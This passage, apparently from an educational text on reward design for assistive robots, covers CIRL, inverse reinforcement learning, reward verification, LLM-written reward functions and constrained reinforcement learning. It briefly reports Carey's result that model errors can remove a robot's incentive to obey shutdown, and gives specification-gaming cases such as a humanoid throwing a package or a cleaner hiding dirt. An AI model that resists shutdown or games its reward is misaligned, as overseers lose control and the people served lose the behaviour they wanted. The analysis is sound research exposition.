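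This reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain. When it is 99% sure, a perfect answer adds only 0.02 points, so even slight annoyance at being interrupted would outweigh it. The father's mistakes also matter more. A robot that is 80% sure should still ask him even if he is wrong up to a third of the time, but one that is 99% sure should act alone if he is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

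This is a problem when the robot's certainty is unjustified. If none of the rewards it considers allows for sentimental value, more evidence may only make it more confident in the wrong one. When the father then says "leave it", the robot may treat his words as a mistake. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such errors in the robot's model can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Uncertainty about the reward is therefore a poor substitute for an off switch that works whatever the robot has concluded.

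### Teaching and interpreting

Fisac and colleagues proposed a solution to the game for a person who makes mistakes. The person is pedagogic, meaning she considers what the robot will learn from her actions, and the robot is pragmatic, meaning it interprets her actions with this in mind. The researchers tested the solution in a simulated kitchen where a cook and a robot prepare a meal from spinach, tomatoes and bread, and only the cook knows the recipe.

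In one case, the cook wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. She waits on her second turn. A robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning learns too little from this, because it assumes she acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. The pragmatic robot infers that a cook who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

With four possible recipes, the two methods produced the right meal this often:

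| Simulated cook | Standard inverse reinforcement learning | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic cook |
|---|---|---|
| Very inconsistent (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Moderately consistent (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Fairly consistent (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Always chooses the best action | 71% | 100% |

A robot that picked one of the four recipes at random would be right 25% of the time, so neither method helped much with a very inconsistent cook. The better results also depend on the cook and the robot having matching models of each other. Fisac and colleagues note that several conventions can work equally well. If a person thinks the blue button means "bring the red cup", she will press it when she wants that cup, and a robot with the opposite convention will bring the wrong cup every time.

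Exact solutions are practical only for small problems like this kitchen. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues extended the approach to the video game *Minecraft*, where an assistant helped people build structures without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals they had in mind. Their system, AssistanceZero, combined planning with a neural network that predicted the person's actions and the rewards. In a study with real players, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. However, wrong guesses are less serious in *Minecraft* than in a kitchen, because a misplaced block is much easier to undo than a scald.

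### Asking for the right demonstration

A home robot that asks about everything would be a nuisance. Merker and colleagues give it a way to choose its questions. A feature that a person attends to, such as how upright the cup is, should have similar values in all her demonstrations, while the value of one she neglects should vary widely. The robot compares this variation with that in simulated demonstrations where people did or didn't attend to each feature. It then names the feature she seems to have neglected, for example by saying it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

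When the robot learns from these demonstrations, it gives each feature its own β instead of using a single β for all of them. The first demonstrations then have little effect on what it infers about the neglected feature, while the new ones mainly affect that feature. In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this generally recovered the intended reward faster than asking about random features. When Merker and colleagues added four irrelevant objects, such as an apple and a fork, a language model first removed them from the list. This avoids pointless questions, but the robot will also never ask about a feature that the language model wrongly removes.

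Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm to carry a mug. Each person worked under three conditions. Before they gave new demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, acted out what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was unsure about. In every condition, they gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, the distance to a person and the distance to a laptop.

| | No guidance | Robot acts out its policy | Robot names the feature |
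|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward score | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Naming the feature improved the reward score by about 2% of its full range over the test trajectories, while new demonstrations in the other conditions made it slightly worse. The differences in workload and preference were not significant. Some participants liked seeing the robot's own attempt because they could correct it instead of starting over.

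Much of the gain came from how the program weighted the demonstrations. Without the weights, naming the feature gave −0.017, no better than the other conditions. When the researchers applied the weights in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that a robot can justify these weights only if it has told the person what to attend to. People responded to the explanation, and most said they concentrated on the feature it named. When they only watched the robot, they often misidentified the problem.

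The robot's task was easier in this study because its explanation always named the right feature and the participants had already heard that all four features mattered. The study therefore tests whether a robot can direct someone's attention to a known aim. A home robot would also have to discover aims that nobody has listed.

*Masked IRL* (2025), by Minyoung Hwang and colleagues, combines demonstrations with speech. It uses a language model to work out from a person's instruction which details of a demonstration matter. If the daughter says "keep it away from his papers", the robot can ignore the colour of the table. Instructions can be vague too, so the method also uses the demonstrations to interpret them.

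### Can behaviour reveal values without assumptions?

The deepest objection concerns the model of human choice itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate what a person wants from their planner, the error-prone process that turns wants into actions. A robot sees only the actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

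In the vase example, the daughter went round the table on nine trips out of ten. With β at 1, this implied a penalty of 2.3 for passing close to the vase. With β at −1, it implies a bonus of 2.1, which would mean that she likes to pass close to the vase but tends to choose whatever she wants least. This is absurd, but it predicts her behaviour equally well, so watching her for longer wouldn't rule it out.

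The father's fourth whisky is a less absurd example. He may want the drink and be choosing well, or he may want to protect his health and be giving in to temptation. A robot that accepts the first explanation would pour the drink, while one that accepts the second might remind him of his limit. More data would not settle this question, as it would in the case of the missing cat, because both explanations can predict the same behaviour in every home.

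When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are useless. One is that the father wants nothing and just behaves as he does. Another is that he always wants to do exactly what he does, so he never makes a mistake. A sensible explanation also has to include how strongly each bias affects him, which makes the program longer. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that he wants the opposite and always chooses badly, adds almost nothing to its length.

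The proof applies only to "reasonable" programming languages. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are always more complex. They support the conjecture with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and people, and even with the order of questions.

Armstrong and Mindermann also reply to their own objection. People constantly infer what others want, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Researchers could try to identify these assumptions and build them into robots. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions because they specify what counts as sensible behaviour and what people are likely to want.

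Some researchers assume that people make particular mistakes. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Others start from noisy rationality and let a program learn how people depart from it. Mark Beliaev and Ramtin Pedarsani (2025) estimate how expert each demonstrator is so the program can allow for their errors. All these methods need a starting assumption about how people go wrong.

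The robot could ask the father whether he regrets the fourth whisky. His answer is useful evidence, but it is also behaviour, so the robot has to assume that he knows whether he regrets it and isn't just saying what his daughter wants to hear. That is often a reasonable assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out inference without assumptions, but they accept that current methods can work well on well-specified problems. For carrying a cup, assuming noisy rationality may be accurate enough. For the whisky, the assumption about the father's self-control determines what the robot infers, so designers who choose it are also partly deciding which of his preferences should count.

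### Testing a robot's reward with a few questions

People may want to check a robot's reward before they let the robot into a home, however it got that reward. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) tried to design a test that any robot could take, like a driving test, with as few questions as possible. They count a robot as aligned if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function. An approximate version lets the policy fall short of optimal by up to ε in any situation.

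Testing can take fewer questions than learning because the tester doesn't need to know the robot's exact weights. She only needs to know that they lead to the right choices. Suppose a reward depends only on seconds and spills, and the designers want a spill to count as much as 80 seconds, as in the drink robot's original reward. Two questions go a long way:

1. Is a clean run of 80 seconds better than a run of 40 seconds with a spill? A robot that says yes counts a spill as worse than 40 seconds.
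2. Is a run of 40 seconds with a spill better than a clean run of 140 seconds? A robot that says yes counts a spill as less bad than 100 seconds.

If a robot answers yes to both questions, it values a spill at between 40 and 100 seconds. If no choice in the home depends on where in this range the value lies, the robot will make the same choices as the designers would, even if its weights differ from theirs.

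Brown and colleagues generalise this. For every situation, they compare each best action a with each worse action b and require that

$$w'\cdot\big(\Phi^{(s,a)}-\Phi^{(s,b)}\big)>0$$

Here w′ holds the robot's weights. Φ is the expected total of each feature, with later amounts discounted, if the robot takes the action in situation s and then follows the person's best policy. Any weights that meet all the conditions are aligned. The tester can compute the conditions once and use them for every robot. She can check them by reading the robot's weights, or by querying its rewards or values in particular situations or its preferences between trajectories.

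Brown and colleagues prove that if the tester can also design the environments, two tests can be enough to verify alignment across an infinite family of them. By contrast, the number of questions needed to learn a reward keeps growing, though only logarithmically.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the robot acts rationally on its reward and that this reward is a weighted sum of features the robot shares with the tester. Many robots trained with neural networks meet neither condition, and if a robot can't report its preferences, the tester can only use its actions. Brown and colleagues show that asking for actions can't establish exact alignment, so they tried approximate tests for such robots in gridworlds. For people who can't write down their own reward, they tested another approximate method in a driving simulation.

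In the exact test, the tester must also know the right reward. If she has to infer it from the father's choices, any mistake in her model of him can make her test wrong too. If her list of features leaves out the cat, a robot can pass the whole test and still step on the cat.

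## How can people and language models write better reward functions?

If the list of features leaves out the cat, both the reward function and the test will be flawed. Shi and Knox therefore begin their design method with this list. The method is meant to help people who are not experts in reinforcement learning turn a plain description of a task into a weighted sum of measured outcomes.

### From a task description to a list of terms

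The designer writes down every objective she can think of, asks why each one matters, and asks the same about the answers. In Shi and Knox's driving example, avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes are both ways of saving money, so "minimise cost" replaces them. The drink robot's designer might start with "hurry", "don't spill" and "keep to the middle of the corridor". Hurrying matters because the tea gets cold and the man dislikes waiting. Keeping to the middle matters only because there is furniture along the walls, so that objective becomes "don't break things".

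She then replaces each of these deeper objectives with outcomes that a robot or simulator can measure, such as the seconds until the handover, the temperature of the tea and the millilitres delivered. If a robot could game one measurement, Shi and Knox advise adding others until gaming them all at once would require roughly the behaviour she wanted. For example, a robot could avoid spills by carrying a nearly empty cup, but it would then score badly on millilitres delivered.

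The list of outcomes soon grows long, and its items overlap. Shi and Knox draw the outcomes as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and assign each outcome a measurement cost. A set of measurements covers an outcome if it includes that outcome or covers all of its direct causes. The designer wants to cover everything she cares about at the lowest measurement cost.

Suppose she cares about how much tea reaches the man and about stains on the carpet.

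| Outcome | Direct causes in the graph | Cost of measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Tea poured | None | 1 |
| Tea spilt | None | 3 |
| Tea delivered | Tea poured, tea spilt | 2 |
| Carpet stain | Tea spilt | 10 |

Measuring tea poured and tea spilt covers both tea delivered and stains at a cost of 4, compared with 12 for measuring those outcomes directly. Shi and Knox prove that choosing the lowest-cost measurements that cover the outcomes is equivalent to the standard problem of cutting every path through a network at the lowest cost, which existing algorithms solve exactly and efficiently.

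The proof takes the graph as given. If the graph leaves out where the tea lands, the reward is the same for a puddle on the kitchen tiles as for a stain on the carpet. Replacing effects with causes is also in tension with the advice to reward outcomes rather than methods. A designer who believed that only sharp turns cause spills could penalise sharp turns instead, and the robot would then incur no penalty if it tripped and spilled the tea. If she isn't sure of the causes, she should probably pay to measure the spill.

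### Fitting the weights with questions

Designers can set the weights by asking a person to choose between hypothetical outcomes. If the drink robot's reward has only two terms, time and spills, the designers need to know how many seconds of waiting are as bad as a spill. Suppose they start with a range of 0 to 160 seconds. They ask the man whether he would rather have a clean run of 120 seconds or a run of 40 seconds with a spill. The runs differ by 80 seconds, the middle of the range. If he picks the clean run, a spill is worse than 80 seconds of waiting, and the next question tests 120. Each answer halves the range, so after five questions it is only 5 seconds wide.

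With more terms, the possible weights form a region with many dimensions, and each question cuts it near its centre. The number of questions then grows no faster than in proportion to

$$n\log\frac{nR}{\epsilon}$$

where n is the number of terms, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error that the designers will accept. Because of the logarithm, demanding ten times the precision adds only a fixed number of questions per term.

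This bound assumes that every answer is right. Each question splits the remaining region, so either answer is consistent with all the earlier ones. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, since nobody has to resolve contradictions, but it also means that no contradiction will reveal a mistake. If the man answers the first question wrongly, the range becomes 0 to 80 seconds, and no later answer can raise it above 80. If he answers each question correctly 90% of the time, he gets all five right only 59% of the time. The last questions are also the hardest, because each offers him two runs that he likes almost equally. Models that treat his choices as noisy, such as the Bradley-Terry formula, can recover from a wrong answer, though they give less definite weights.

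Shi and Knox report no experiment or user study. Their results concern the choice of terms and the number of questions, and leave open whether non-experts can carry out the first step and whether a robot trained on the finished reward would treat people better.

### Can people without training write rewards?

Non-experts may work with rewards better than many researchers assume. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people videos of a simulated robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car with a passenger. The participants then had to specify an objective that would produce the same behaviour, once as a goal and once as a reward. For the goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. For the reward, they filled in a grid of points for taking a certain action while a certain fact was true, such as 50 points for ending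 the task while holding the suitcase.

Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier. People often listed facts that were true only partway through the video, such as that the robot should be holding the suitcase, which it had put down by the end. When the researchers added animations to show which facts stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. In another version, where 15 people gave points for facts alone, both figures were 67%.

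Participants still preferred goals to rewards. In the main study, they spent an average of 82 seconds on a goal and 149 seconds on a reward, and they rated the reward task as more work.

These tasks were small, with six or seven facts and no randomness, and the participants had already seen a video of the behaviour their reward functions were supposed to produce. Someone designing a home robot has no such video, and her list of facts may not include the vase. Rani and colleagues also counted a reward as correct if the behaviour in the video was optimal under it. About a fifth of the correct rewards gave some other behaviour an equally high score, and the researchers did not test how any of the correct rewards ranked poorer runs.

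### The trajectory alignment coefficient

The trajectory alignment coefficient is the scale from −1 to 1 on which Muslimani and colleagues compare a reward function's ranking of runs with a person's. It goes through the runs pair by pair:

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties.

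The table applies this to four runs of the drink robot, first with its original reward and then with a penalty of 4 or 5 points for delivering a nearly empty cup.

| Run | Man's ranking | Original return | 4-point penalty | 5-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, full cup | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hurried, with a spill | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fast, nearly empty cup | 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Waits in the kitchen for 80 s | 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
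| Coefficient | | 0.33 | 0.91 | 1 |

Four runs make six pairs. The original reward orders four correctly and two incorrectly, so the coefficient is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. With a penalty of 4, the reward orders five correctly and ties one, so the coefficient is 5/√30, or 0.91.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked with a version of the food-and-water grid and saw a simulated domain expert's ranking of 12 runs. In each round, they picked one of two reward functions. They chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw each function's coefficient. With the coefficients, their workload ratings also fell from 3.2 to 2.0 on a scale of 1 to 7. The simulated expert ranked the runs by the task's own score,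 so nobody had to rank them by hand and the ranking contained no human errors.

The coefficient counts every pair of runs equally, so ranking a run that scalds someone's hand above one that ends with a cold cup of tea lowers it no more than a trivial swap does. It also covers only the runs on the list. The reward in the last column of the table gets a perfect score even though it ignores the cat. Muslimani and colleagues advise ranking different kinds of runs. For a home robot, these would include some that nobody wants to see, such as one in which the robot steps on the cat.

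### Reward code written by language models

Designers can also hand over the trial and error. Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern for having a language model write rewards and revise them:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short Python programs.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy in simulation under each one.
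3. The system keeps the reward whose policy did best at the task.
4. The language model receives that reward, along with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes a new batch.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated arm that had to press a button. All eight ran without errors, but the policies trained with them had success rates from 0% to 89%. The language model's first attempt may therefore be useless, and much of the strength of iterative reward design comes from training policies and comparing them.

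Eureka's feedback consists of numbers, so it doesn't distinguish between policies that behave differently but get the same scores. A simulated humanoid that was supposed to push a package to a target learned to throw it. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) added a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. Their system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks. The model then scores videos of each policy on every subtask and explains what went wrong.

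At one stage, the humanoid pushed the package with its torso, although the instruction called for its hands. RDA changed the reward for moving the package forward so that it scaled with the contact of whichever hand touched the package less, and a humanoid that used one hand or neither earned nothing for moving it. The policy had succeeded at the task from early on, but its score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search, compared with 0.28 for Eureka's policy.

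Lee and colleagues compared the methods in simulation on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks. "Instruction" in the table is the score for following the instruction, from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Tabletop: success | Tabletop: instruction | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | Slightly above RDA | 0.47 |
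| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

A sparse reward of 1 for success reached only 0.17 on the tabletop tasks. The dense hand-written rewards came with the benchmarks, whereas each search could choose among 20 or 40 reward functions, so the comparison doesn't show that an engineer with the same amount of computing would do worse. The language model GPT-4.1, rather than people, gave the instruction scores. A related model, GPT-5, had guided the search, and the two may overlook the same faults.

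Comparisons between such systems are hard to trust when each research group uses its own tasks and training methods. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, compared six published methods on up to 21 simulated tasks under the same conditions. REvolve did best overall, and the other five were surprisingly close to each other. Of 30 design choices the researchers tested separately, only four clearly helped, including giving the language model a summary of the feedback. Two new methods that combined simple choices then took first and second place.

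The policies improved with more rounds of revision, but the rewards did not become more similar to the benchmarks' hand-written ones. Evidently, quite different rewards can train successful policies, so a policy's success alone is weak evidence that its reward ranks other behaviour sensibly.

### Does the search need a good reward to begin with?

The system needs a measure of success to decide which reward to keep. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma in *REvolve*, because anyone who could write a good measure of success could arguably write a good reward just as easily, in which case the language model adds little.

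For many tasks this goes too far, because the measure of success and the training reward serve different purposes, as they do in the optimal-reward framework. A switch that detects whether the arm pressed a button is enough to choose between two trained policies, but an untrained arm may never reach the button and so never learn from the switch. The language model adds smaller rewards for moving towards the button. A measure of success can also be slow, and it need not be a formula.

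REvolve takes advantage of this by having people judge the behaviour. In each round, ten evaluators each watched 20 pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds. They chose the better clip in each pair and ticked what they liked or wanted improved. Their choices gave each reward function a rating, like a chess player's, and GPT-4 altered or combined the higher-rated ones. Seven rounds make 1,400 comparisons. In the driving task, the learning cars took 56 million steps over those rounds, too many for people to score by hand.

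Hazra and colleagues then asked new evaluators to compare the finished policies. For driving, the ratings were 1586 for a human driver, 1575 for REvolve, 1499 for a version of Eureka with human feedback, and 1397 for an expert's hand-written reward. On the usual chess scale, the 178-point gap between REvolve and the expert's reward means that people would prefer REvolve's driving about 74% of the time. REvolve also came first in the other two tasks, a running humanoid and a hand opening a door. These results answer the objection well, because people who might have struggled to write the rewards could still judge the resulting behaviour.

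Judging a reward from clips of the car's driving works only for what the judges see. When Hazra and colleagues used the winning reward to train cars in heavier traffic, the cars' runs lasted an average of 135 steps out of a possible 1,000, while the human driver completed all 1,000. The researchers suspect that the cars' vision missed oncoming traffic, so the reward may not be to blame. But the near tie with the human driver applied only to the conditions in the clips. The evaluators also watched the car from outside, and a passenger might have judged it differently.

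Demonstrations provide another way to measure the quality of a reward function. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model recordings of an expert and of random behaviour, without describing the task. The model writes reward code that should score the expert's situations high and the others low, then revises it after seeing which situations the code scored wrongly. The method trains a policy on the best version, adds the policy's behaviour to the examples that should score low, and continues the search.

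On four simulated walking and running tasks, policies trained on GRACE's rewards, which GPT-4o wrote as code, earned 77% to 97% as much reward as policies trained on the true reward. They beat GAIL, an established imitation method, when GAIL had 10 demonstrations, but GAIL did better on the humanoid when it had 200. Engineers can also read GRACE's code, which they can't do with a neural network.

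GRACE scores behaviour by its resemblance to the expert's instead of by a measure of success, so, like inverse reinforcement learning, it has trouble accounting for a cat that never appears in the recordings. It also treats every new policy's behaviour as a low-scoring example, so it could penalise a robot that had found a better route than the expert's.

RDA's measure comes partly from its instructions. The humanoid benchmark had no written task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them, and their instruction for the package task was already to keep contact and push. The search made that requirement precise enough to train on. If the instruction had only been to get the package to the target, a robot could have complied by throwing it. For the drink robot, a search could turn "don't startle him" into code, but someone has to think of including it in the instructions.

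### Scoring a robot from video

A model that watches video can also supply the reward itself. Some systems compare a video with a written description of the task and reward similarity. Others estimate from the images how far the task has progressed. RoboReward (2026) is a general-purpose reward model for robots based on a vision-language model. Such models don't need a simulator's data, so they suit real homes. For training in simulation, Lee and colleagues prefer rewards written as code because large video models need a lot of computation to run across thousands of simulated robots and are hard to correct when they reward the wrong thing. They also find similarity scores too coarse, since different failures can get the same score.

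If a drink robot received its progress score as reward at every step, it could earn the most by standing beside the armchair with the cup, like the care-home robot that never delivered its tray. Designers can avoid this by rewarding only changes in the score, as in potential-based shaping.

The speed of a clumsy walk, like the force on a patient's arm, is hard to judge from video. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, raters' judgements of humanoid robots correlated at only 0.26 with the benchmark scores, even lower than for the care tasks. The researchers expect models to have difficulty where people do, and suggest giving them measurements such as speed as well as images. They also found that a model had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result, a problem that people noticed and fixed by having the clips rendered again.

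Searching makes such errors more harmful. Suppose a video model wrongly passes 5% of failed policies, and none of the candidates does the task properly. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one candidate passes is 34% with eight candidates and 87% with 40. The search then selects a policy because of the model's error. Trying more candidates still helps when some are good, as it did for RDA, but the selected policy needs to be checked in some other way.

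### Success at the task and benefit to people

Most of these systems have found rewards that train successful policies in simulation, and their rewards sometimes beat hand-written ones. A follow-up to Eureka also taught a physical four-legged robot to balance. None of these tests measured whether someone who lived with the robot was better off.

The simulated care tasks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* come closest to testing whether a robot's behaviour benefits people, because their benchmark has a separate reward for what a patient would prefer. The robot that pressed far too hard while scratching an arm scored poorly on that reward. All nine humanoid policies that earned at least 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling moved in ways that raters found unnatural, and the researchers could earn about as much reward with scripts that made the robot hop backwards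 or rock in place. Low naturalness scores are a weaker warning, because an odd gait may be harmless in an empty warehouse, but it matters if it frightens someone nearby.

For the drink robot, the household could decide which outcomes count and rank a dozen varied runs, and the designers could fit the weights and check the coefficient. A language model could then add potential-based rewards for intermediate progress, but it would not be allowed to change the outcome terms. The designers should also keep at least one measurement out of the search, such as the force on the man's hand when he takes the cup. If the search never uses that force to choose a reward, a high reading can still reveal a problem that the other scores don't show.

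## Should safety be part of the reward or a separate limit?

The drink robot's designers could penalise high force on the man's hand as part of the reward, or they could leave force out of the reward and require it to stay below a limit. Enough reward from elsewhere can outweigh a penalty, but a limit, or constraint, rules out any policy that exceeds it, however much reward that policy would earn.

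### A delivery robot with two policies

Suppose a hospital robot can follow a fast policy or a slow one. Under the fast policy, it makes 10 deliveries an hour and has one harmful contact with a person every 50 hours on average. Under the slow policy, it makes 6 deliveries an hour and has one harmful contact every 1,000 hours.

If a delivery earns 1 point and a contact loses w points, the fast policy earns 10 − 0.02w an hour and the slow one 6 − 0.001w. The slow policy scores higher only if w is more than about 211. If the designers double the points per delivery, the threshold rises to about 421. With a penalty of 300, the slow policy would therefore score higher before the change and the fast one after it, although nobody decided that contacts matter less.

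A limit of 0.005 contacts an hour selects the slow policy in both cases. Researchers call this a constrained problem and write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here r is the reward at each step, c is the harm at each step, and d is the limit on expected harm.

The limit still involves a trade-off. The hospital gives up about 211 deliveries for each contact it avoids by rejecting the fast policy. But it doesn't have to work out that ratio, or revise it whenever someone changes the reward.

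A limit on average harm also has a loophole. If the robot follows the fast policy in a random 21% of hours and the slow one in the rest, it averages 0.005 contacts and 6.84 deliveries an hour. This meets the limit and achieves more deliveries than the slow policy, but anyone who meets the robot in a fast hour faces four times the permitted risk. The hospital could close the loophole by applying the limit to every hour separately.

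Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement learning researcher, explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) that the best policy for a constrained problem may have to choose actions at random. He adds that random choices are hard to justify in engineering, because people want to know why a machine did what it did.

### How training enforces a limit

Many training methods turn the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training. The robot learns from r − λc, where r is the reward and c is the harm. The training program raises the weight λ while average harm is above the limit and lowers it when harm is below. If the designers double the points for a delivery, λ can roughly double without manual adjustment.

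No fixed value of λ has quite the same effect as the limit. In the hospital example, the fast policy scores higher when λ is below about 211, and the slow one scores higher when it is above. At the threshold, both policies and every mixture of them earn about 5.79 points an hour, so the reward gives the robot no reason to choose the 21% mixture. Szepesvári concludes more generally that even the best exchange rate between reward and harm can't always replace the limit.

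Some methods called constraints still use a fixed weight. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a simulated cleaner could raise its score by covering dirt, or by picking it up and never delivering it. The "constraint" is a fixed penalty for these two tricks, so it doesn't address tricks that nobody has identified, and its weight still needs tuning. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), the researchers needed a larger weight to get similar results after they made falling into a hole count for less. Setting the weight very high also has drawbacks. According to *CSPO* (2026), large penalties can make learning unstable and the resulting behaviour too cautious.

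Combining a limit with penalties badly can reward violations. One technique treats a violation as a probability that the run ends, and scales down all the rewards at that step accordingly. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for progress and loses 3 for jerky movement, a total of −2. If it also breaks a limit and the probability is 0.5, the total rises to −1. At a probability of 1 the total is 0, so the robot does best by breaking the limit completely. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) avoids this by rewarding smooth movement instead of penalising jerky movement, which leaves no negative terms, so a violation can only lower the return.

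### Can one number express what people want?

If the reward hypothesis is right, any goal, including a safe one, corresponds to some reward function. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out when this is true. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories and of gambles between histories. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions.

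| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
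| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount factor |

Completeness already excludes goals whose values someone is unable to compare, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

A limit can break independence. With a limit of 0.005 contacts an hour, the hospital ranks the slow policy above the fast one because only the slow policy meets the limit. Now suppose the robot is switched off for four hours in five under either policy. The slow policy then averages 1.2 deliveries and 0.0002 contacts an hour, and the fast one averages 2 deliveries and 0.004 contacts. Both now meet the limit, so the hospital ranks the fast policy higher. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with abstract rewards.

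A defender of the reward hypothesis could say that this counts against the limit. If the robot hits a patient, her injury is just as bad even if the robot was off for the rest of the day. This is a fair criticism of averaging over idle hours, but the hospital could fix the problem by limiting contacts per working hour. The limit is also practical because people can agree on a maximum contact rate without agreeing on how much to penalise each contact.

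Strict priorities violate continuity, because if avoiding contact always came before making deliveries, no number of deliveries could make up for the slightest risk of contact. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which such preferences need a ranked list of rewards instead of a single one. For the hospital, however, a strict priority would be worse than a limit. It would keep the robot parked, since even the slow policy carries some risk and a parked robot carries none.

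### Goals that depend on more than one step

A standard reward function cannot express some goals, even when they involve no safety limit. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that certain tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. One example is always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

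Suppose a hospital robot goes through two corridors on every trip, and staff similarly want it to keep left in both or right in both, so that they can predict where it will be. Its reward in each corridor depends only on the corridor and the side, and its return is the sum of the two rewards. For both consistent choices to be best, each must earn the maximum return, say 10. The two inconsistent choices, left then right and right then left, together use the same four rewards as the two consistent ones, so their returns must also add up to 20. Neither can earn more than 10, so each earns exactly 10, and these rewards give the robot no reason to be consistent.

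The designers can solve this by including the robot's earlier choice in its description of the situation, so that the reward in the second corridor can depend on what the robot did in the first. The result therefore mainly shows what information the reward needs as input.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for finding a suitable reward in a small, fully described environment, or establishing that none exists. They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This result is more worrying for home robots, since a designer might need to fit a separate reward to each home.

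### Reward is enough, or not enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, say that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Their main hypothesis, which they distinguish from the reward hypothesis, is about the abilities that maximising a reward can produce. For example, a kitchen robot that maximised cleanliness would need to recognise dirty utensils and might learn to persuade children to make less mess. They suggest that many different rewards could produce similar abilities.

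In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose the hospital robot has a third policy, with 6.5 deliveries and 0.004 contacts an hour. The table gives the hourly return for three sizes of penalty, with each delivery worth 1 point.

| Policy | 150 points per contact | 200 points | 250 points |
|---|---|---|---|
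| Fast | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Middle | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Slow | 5.85 | 5.8 | 5.75 |

No penalty for contact makes the middle policy the best of the three. It beats the slow policy only if the penalty is below about 167 points per contact, and the fast policy only if the penalty is above about 219. But if the hospital doesn't allow random mixtures of policies, the middle policy is the best of the three under a limit of 0.005.

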